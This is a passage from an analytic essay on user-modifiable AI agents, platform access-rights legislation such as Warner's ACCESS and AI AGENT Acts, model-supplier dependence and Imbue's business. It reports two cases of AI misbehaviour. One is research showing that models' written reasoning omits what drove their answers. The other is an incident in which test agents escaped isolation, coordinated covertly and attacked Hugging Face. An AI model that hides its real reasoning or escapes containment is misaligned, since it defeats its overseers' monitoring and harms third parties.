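Many people would rather not modify their software. Litt himself told Qiu, "I don't want to mod most of my software most of the time." But he wants to be able to, and he wants a gentle slope from using a program to changing it, so that people can stop wherever they like. Elsewhere in the conversation, Qiu said she wants software that users can modify because it is "a question of control". She similarly told Boulos that modifying software is only a means of making sure it never controls her.

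People can also benefit from changes that somebody else makes. Litt cited the researcher Bonnie Nardi, who studied how offices use spreadsheets and found that usually one colleague was good at Excel and helped the others. That colleague knows the problem, sits nearby and doesn't work for Microsoft. This seems to me the best answer to the objection, but it is incomplete, because somebody with no such colleague and no wish to tinker will live with whatever settings the maker chose. The maker's incentives therefore still matter even when the software is fully modifiable.

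Ordinary users struggle with agents even when they aren't trying to change them. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents and then watched 31 people use two of them, OpenAI's Operator and a general-purpose agent called Manus. None had used an agent before, though most used AI tools daily. Each person thought aloud while working on two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

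Most participants completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were doable, and they generally rated the agents' usability as good or excellent. But they often didn't know what an agent could do, what it needed from them or how to correct it. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error. Operator tended to freeze without showing a message, and some people blamed themselves. One participant wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". Another complained that the agent had never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, which supports Qiu's point that an agent should ask when information is missing.

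Participants' reactions to the agents' progress logs fit her case less well. Some enjoyed following the reasoning, some ignored it, and some found it exhausting. One called it "non-stop spewing", and another couldn't tell whether "clicking element" was a fault or just jargon. When the agents made slides by writing web code, people who didn't know the code couldn't supervise the work. Better models have since replaced the versions in the study, so its error count is dated. The problem with the logs may last longer, because an agent that can do more in one go also leaves more to read.

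A user can also feel in control without having control. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues from Google and the consultancy Gemic followed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits between April and June 2025. Participants often said that AI had made them better at finishing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions or dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to shape large systems and institutions, the kind of power that concerns Qiu most. One exception was a father in Singapore who had learned enough about autism to judge how good his son's clinicians were.

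People kept these feelings even after serious failures. A business owner's chatbot kept promising her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it with ten hours left before the meeting, yet she went on using it. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains and to use AI with the fewest limits, though they may have the least to fall back on when it is wrong. Beacock and colleagues warn that a stronger sense of agency may not bring material gains or lasting ability. They studied chatbots, not agents, but their findings suggest that Qiu can't treat popularity or satisfaction as proof that a tool has given people control.

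Qiu told Litt about a similar experience. She wrote with the language model GPT-4.5 for about a month and loved it, because the ideas flowed and she had no writer's block. Then she put a piece aside for a week, reread it, found that it was "not me at all" and rewrote it without AI. Although she had been free to read and change every word, the model had still pulled her towards the most likely thought.

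### When the reasoning misleads

An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

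This weakens inspection where Qiu needs it most. An agent that favours one airline might write that the flight leaves at a better time, which could be true. Editing that sentence wouldn't remove the preference. The traveller would do better to compare the agent's purchase with the other fares on offer, much as a Bouncer user checks the hidden posts themselves. But a small bias shows up only over many bookings, and one person may take only a few flights a year. Finding it would probably require records from many travellers, or an auditor with permission to test the agent.

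## What stands in the way: platforms, large models and money

Suppose a jobseeker builds an agent to handle her LinkedIn messages. It skips recruiters who clearly haven't looked at her profile and drafts replies to the others. She can read and change every rule it follows. LinkedIn can still close her account, because its terms forbid bots.

In the conversation with Boulos that Imbue published, Qiu's example was LinkedIn, whose restrictions she called monopolistic. Boulos compared them to a supermarket selling bananas to Qiu but refusing to sell them to a friend she has sent to buy them.

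The comparison is a little unfair to LinkedIn, because the friend wants only one bunch of bananas, while a bot can copy profiles in bulk. The analytics company hiQ Labs did this to tell employers which of their staff might soon leave, and in 2022 a federal court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Few LinkedIn members would have welcomed that bot, but the same agreement also keeps out the jobseeker's agent, which handles only her own messages.

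Even if LinkedIn allowed every agent, it would keep its main advantage, the recruiters who use it. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more useful to each person as more people join. Qiu concedes that AI doesn't remove it. "No matter how cheap software gets to make," she told Boulos, "network effects are still there." People can't move to another social network and still reach all their friends, and she sees the same problem with Uber and Airbnb. Boulos had learned this at law school, where he tried living without a phone or a computer. His friends arranged parties by text message and told him about them the day after, so he got a phone.

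This concession weakens the claim in Qiu's May 2025 essay that platforms will have to serve people better once people can switch to their own tools. A homemade feed may be much nicer to read than X's, but it still depends on X for the posts.

Apple has a different kind of power over software makers. In autumn 2025 it briefly banned Imbue, which was trying to register its app Sculptor. In Imbue's Decoder transcript, Qiu gave no reason for the ban and called it a trivial example. Imbue had contacts at Apple who could help, but a student with a good app and no contacts might have waited much longer. Mac owners can install software from outside Apple's store, but by default the Mac blocks or warns about programs from developers that Apple hasn't approved. So even with a personal computer, which is Qiu's model for what agents should become, the maker keeps some control over what the owner runs.

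### A right to bring your own agent

Qiu and Boulos want the law to take this decision away from the platforms. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues that people should have a legal right to access their own data and the systems they depend on. Platforms could then no longer turn people away because of the software they use. He thinks existing law can't achieve this. Antitrust law corrects abuses by monopolists, but shutting out other companies' tools is normal across the industry. Anti-discrimination law protects particular groups, but the platforms block everyone alike.

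He writes that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce, which owns the messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop Glean, a company that makes AI search software for businesses, from using Slack's data. In *What Does Agentic AI Mean for Interoperability, User Freedom, and Privacy?* (2025), an interview with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Boulos added that Salesforce had negotiated access to other companies' platforms for its own products. He doesn't expect big platforms to open up without regulation, because they have no real incentive to. The big platforms began letting people download their data years ago, but the files were useless to ordinary people. Boulos said this old idea has become urgent because an AI model can now make sense of the files.

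The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, distinguishes several kinds of access. Data portability would let the jobseeker take her contacts and messages out of LinkedIn. Delegability would let her agent use LinkedIn on her behalf. Back-end interoperability would let her join a rival service and still exchange messages with people on LinkedIn. Qiu and Boulos mostly ask for portability and delegability, but only back-end interoperability does much to weaken network effects. Without it, the jobseeker gets a far better way of using LinkedIn, but leaving would still cut her off from its network.

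*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) suggests that platforms can't keep agents out, because an agent can use the same web pages as a person. Imbue's Bouncer already hides posts on X without X's cooperation. But platforms can detect many agents, and they can sue. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. The paper also warns of unauthorised access to data and of new lock-in to particular systems for building agents.

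Two bills from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, come close to what Boulos wants. Boulos has written favourably about one of them, the ACCESS Act, which Warner first introduced in 2019. The act would require large messaging, photo-sharing and social networking services to let users move their data and connect with rival services on fair terms, according to congress.wiki's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025). Users could also appoint a trusted company to manage their accounts. Warner's office (2025) announced the latest version in May 2025, with a Republican and another Democrat as co-sponsors. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had made no further progress seven months later.

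Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft, is closer to Qiu's vision. It would guarantee agents access to certain large platforms and provide for a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to his office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* gives the threshold for these platforms as 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States.

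The bill would also require agents to act in their users' best interests. If someone shopped with Alexa, Amazon's assistant, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the shopper, not Amazon. This would address Qiu's fear of agents that push sponsored products, and it would protect people who only rent an agent, whom ownership can't protect. But Tech Policy Press points out that agents would first have to understand what a particular consumer wants, and consumers would have to be able to follow what their agents do. Neither is true yet. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026.

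Some states have moved faster. Utah's House passed a Digital Choice Act for social media by 64 votes to 1, and the governor signed it in March 2025, according to Harvard's Ash Center. Five other states, including California and New York, took up similar bills for 2026.

California also considered a broader antitrust bill, SB 1074, which would have covered platforms with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States and owners worth $1 trillion or more. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026) explains that the bill would have barred these platforms from preventing consumers from taking a usable copy of their data or giving it to somebody else. More than 275 organisations supported the bill, though Imbue was not on the committee's list. Until 2030 the bill would have counted only stock-market value, so it would have left out privately held AI companies of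 any size. Google, one of the opponents, said that Europe's comparable law had delayed products and stifled innovation. Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026) reported that the bill stalled in April.

### Other people's data and other people's agents

The privacy objection to these laws is a good one, because other people wrote half of what is in the jobseeker's inbox. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending* criticises the state bills for exposing the data of users who never consented to sharing it. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, told New Hampshire legislators that platforms would have to hand over "social graphs", the records of who knows whom, to unvetted services.

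NetChoice represents companies that would lose control under these laws, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal gives its warning some weight. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and through them the quiz collected data on as many as 87 million users, most of whom had never seen it. Boulos recalls that Warner's ACCESS Act began as a response to that scandal. Yet Facebook made the scandal possible by giving outside software broad access. An access law therefore must limit what an agent may do with other people's data and settle who is responsible if the data leaks after leaving the platform.

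The security objection became more concrete the day Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, when OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 agents carried out the attack, and more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it. Warner cited the incident when he presented his bill. Such an attack gives platforms good reason to ask who is responsible for an agent before letting it in.

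Warner's answer is the registry, which may fit Qiu's vision badly. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a bill that gives access to "trusted" agents that meet privacy and cybersecurity standards. A company can put one agent through an approval process and then sell millions of copies, but Qiu wants each person to be able to rewrite their own agent. Once the jobseeker changes how her agent handles messages, she is using an agent that the FTC has never examined. Regulators could approve a protected core and let users alter the rest, or exempt agents that people build only for themselves. But an exemption would attract scammers, and a platform might struggle to tell their bots from her agent.

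Access rights would also help the biggest AI companies. When Boulos objects that Amazon blocks ChatGPT, he is defending access for a product that Qiu compared to Apple's iOS as a warning. In autumn 2025 Imbue, Anthropic, Intuit and several other companies launched the Agentic Futures Initiative, which works on policy for agents (Boulos, 2025, *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents*). Anthropic sells agents, so it has its own reasons to want platforms open to them. Without a duty of loyalty like the one in Warner's bill, an access law could leave people subject to OpenAI's rules instead of Amazon's.

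### Owning the tool, renting the model

Anthropic also supplies Imbue's users, since Sculptor launched as a way to run Anthropic's Claude. The app ran on users' own computers, but the model ran on Anthropic's servers, at Anthropic's prices and under its rules. In the days after the launch, Qiu went on Decoder and criticized OpenAI's agent tools for creating the same kind of dependence. Two years earlier, Imbue had planned to train very large models of its own.

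A model supplier can withdraw access at short notice. In June 2025 the chief executive of Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the company's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' warning. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Programmers who had chosen Windsurf to use Claude had no say in the decision.

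Personal computers became possible because chips got small and cheap. *All Watched Over*, a Windows on Theory essay from July 2026, contrasts that history with AI, though it is not addressed to Qiu. Companies make AI more capable by spending more on computing power, data and electricity, so the systems keep growing and moving into larger data centres. The few companies that can afford them might capture all the economic value. The essay adds that the United States is falling behind on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It presents concentration in a few companies as a possible default that legislators and the public could still reject.

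The price of a given level of AI ability, however, falls sharply over time as chips improve and developers learn to get the same results from smaller models. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the best closed ones.

Both trends are real, because the best models can keep getting bigger while last year's abilities become cheap. What this means for Qiu's case depends largely on the job. An agent that sorts an inbox only needs to be good enough, so once a cheap model can do that, a better one adds little. But an agent that bargains has to compete. Boulos imagines one that shops for flights and shifts the balance back towards the traveller, but it would be up against the airline's current pricing system, and the airline can spend more. Qiu has written that laws should help the agents people build to be "as powerful as" those of companies with lots of data.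 Falling prices don't guarantee that, since the companies' agents improve too.

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so most people would run them on a rented machine. Albrecht seems to accept this. In a talk that Imbue summarised, he looked forward to a "personal computer" renaissance in which anyone can call up short bursts of large-scale computing. That sounds a lot like the time-sharing of the 1960s, which personal computers replaced in Qiu's history. Qiu's users would still need a supplier for demanding jobs, but someone running an open model could move it to another host if the price went up, whereas a Claude user would have to switch to a different model and hope that the agent still worked.

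### Common Source

Somebody also has to pay for software that people own and change. Qiu told Boulos that software has been so expensive to make that its makers must recoup the money by selling it to people or by "selling us to something". Boulos compared this to making plastic chairs. A mould might cost a couple of million dollars, so the manufacturer has to sell as many five-dollar chairs as it can. In this comparison, AI that writes code could let people make a single chair for themselves without a mould.

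Software needs constant repair, and Qiu thinks the free open-source model leaves too much of that work to exhausted volunteers. Closed-source companies can pay their programmers, but their customers can't change the code. In her conversation with Litt, which Imbue published, Qiu described a middle way called Common Source, a licence that would give users the source code but still require them to pay its creators, perhaps through a subscription that covers maintenance. Users could stop paying if the software broke. If they changed it too much, the creators might no longer be able to help them.

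Litt loved the idea but thought it would be tricky. He said that many attempts to make money from open source have failed, and that someone with the code can now probably make a legally distinct copy. The same ease of coding that lets users adapt Common Source software would therefore let them avoid paying for it. Its makers could still charge for things harder to copy, such as security fixes and a person to call when something breaks. Red Hat built a large business on support for free software, but its customers were mostly organisations with technical staff and budgets.

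Support would also be harder when every copy is different. Litt recalled OpenDoc, an Apple system from the 1990s that let people combine small components from different companies in one document. When something broke, it wasn't clear whom to call. People also had to be willing to buy a tiny feature on its own.

When that conversation took place in late 2025, Common Source was an idea that Imbue was "toying with", and programmers could not use it as a licence. Boulos wrote in November 2025 that Imbue was working on business models for open software.

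### Imbue's own record

Imbue has had investors' money to spend on these problems, but it released its first product only about two years after its large 2023 funding round. In a January 2026 post on Imbue's blog, *A more radical Imbue*, Albrecht recalled that by early 2025 the staff wondered whether they would ever ship a product and whether anyone would use it. They worked late nights to finish Sculptor, which came out with bugs but attracted more attention than they had expected. Some people kept using it week after week. Albrecht considered this better than at least 95% of startups manage, though he gave no figures for users or revenue.

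Albrecht and Qiu were disillusioned nevertheless. The team spent the following months fixing faults and adding features to keep up with competitors. Over the winter holidays the two founders separately concluded that Imbue had lost its way and begun to behave like an ordinary startup, with managers, feature roadmaps and performance targets. Albrecht's remedy was to let employees propose their own projects and make every decision about them. Imbue would release more small, open pieces of software instead of concentrating on "one top-down product". Later in 2026 Imbue's home page featured Studio, Bouncer and Cloud in a Bottle, but not Sculptor.

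The new arrangement applies Qiu's idea of agency to her own staff, and AI coding tools make it more practical than it once would have been. It also carries a risk for users, because several small projects need more upkeep than one, and employees who choose their own work may not choose to fix old bugs. Albrecht even listed user interviews among the startup habits that had distracted the company, calling them fine but "not what matters". That is an odd position for a company that wants to build for people who can't program.

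He says little about money in his post, except that Imbue is about much more than making it. Qiu's own argument suggests that money needs more attention, since she blames bad technology on incentives, not bad people. Imbue's investors will eventually want a return, and the company is trying to earn it from software that customers can copy, change and leave.
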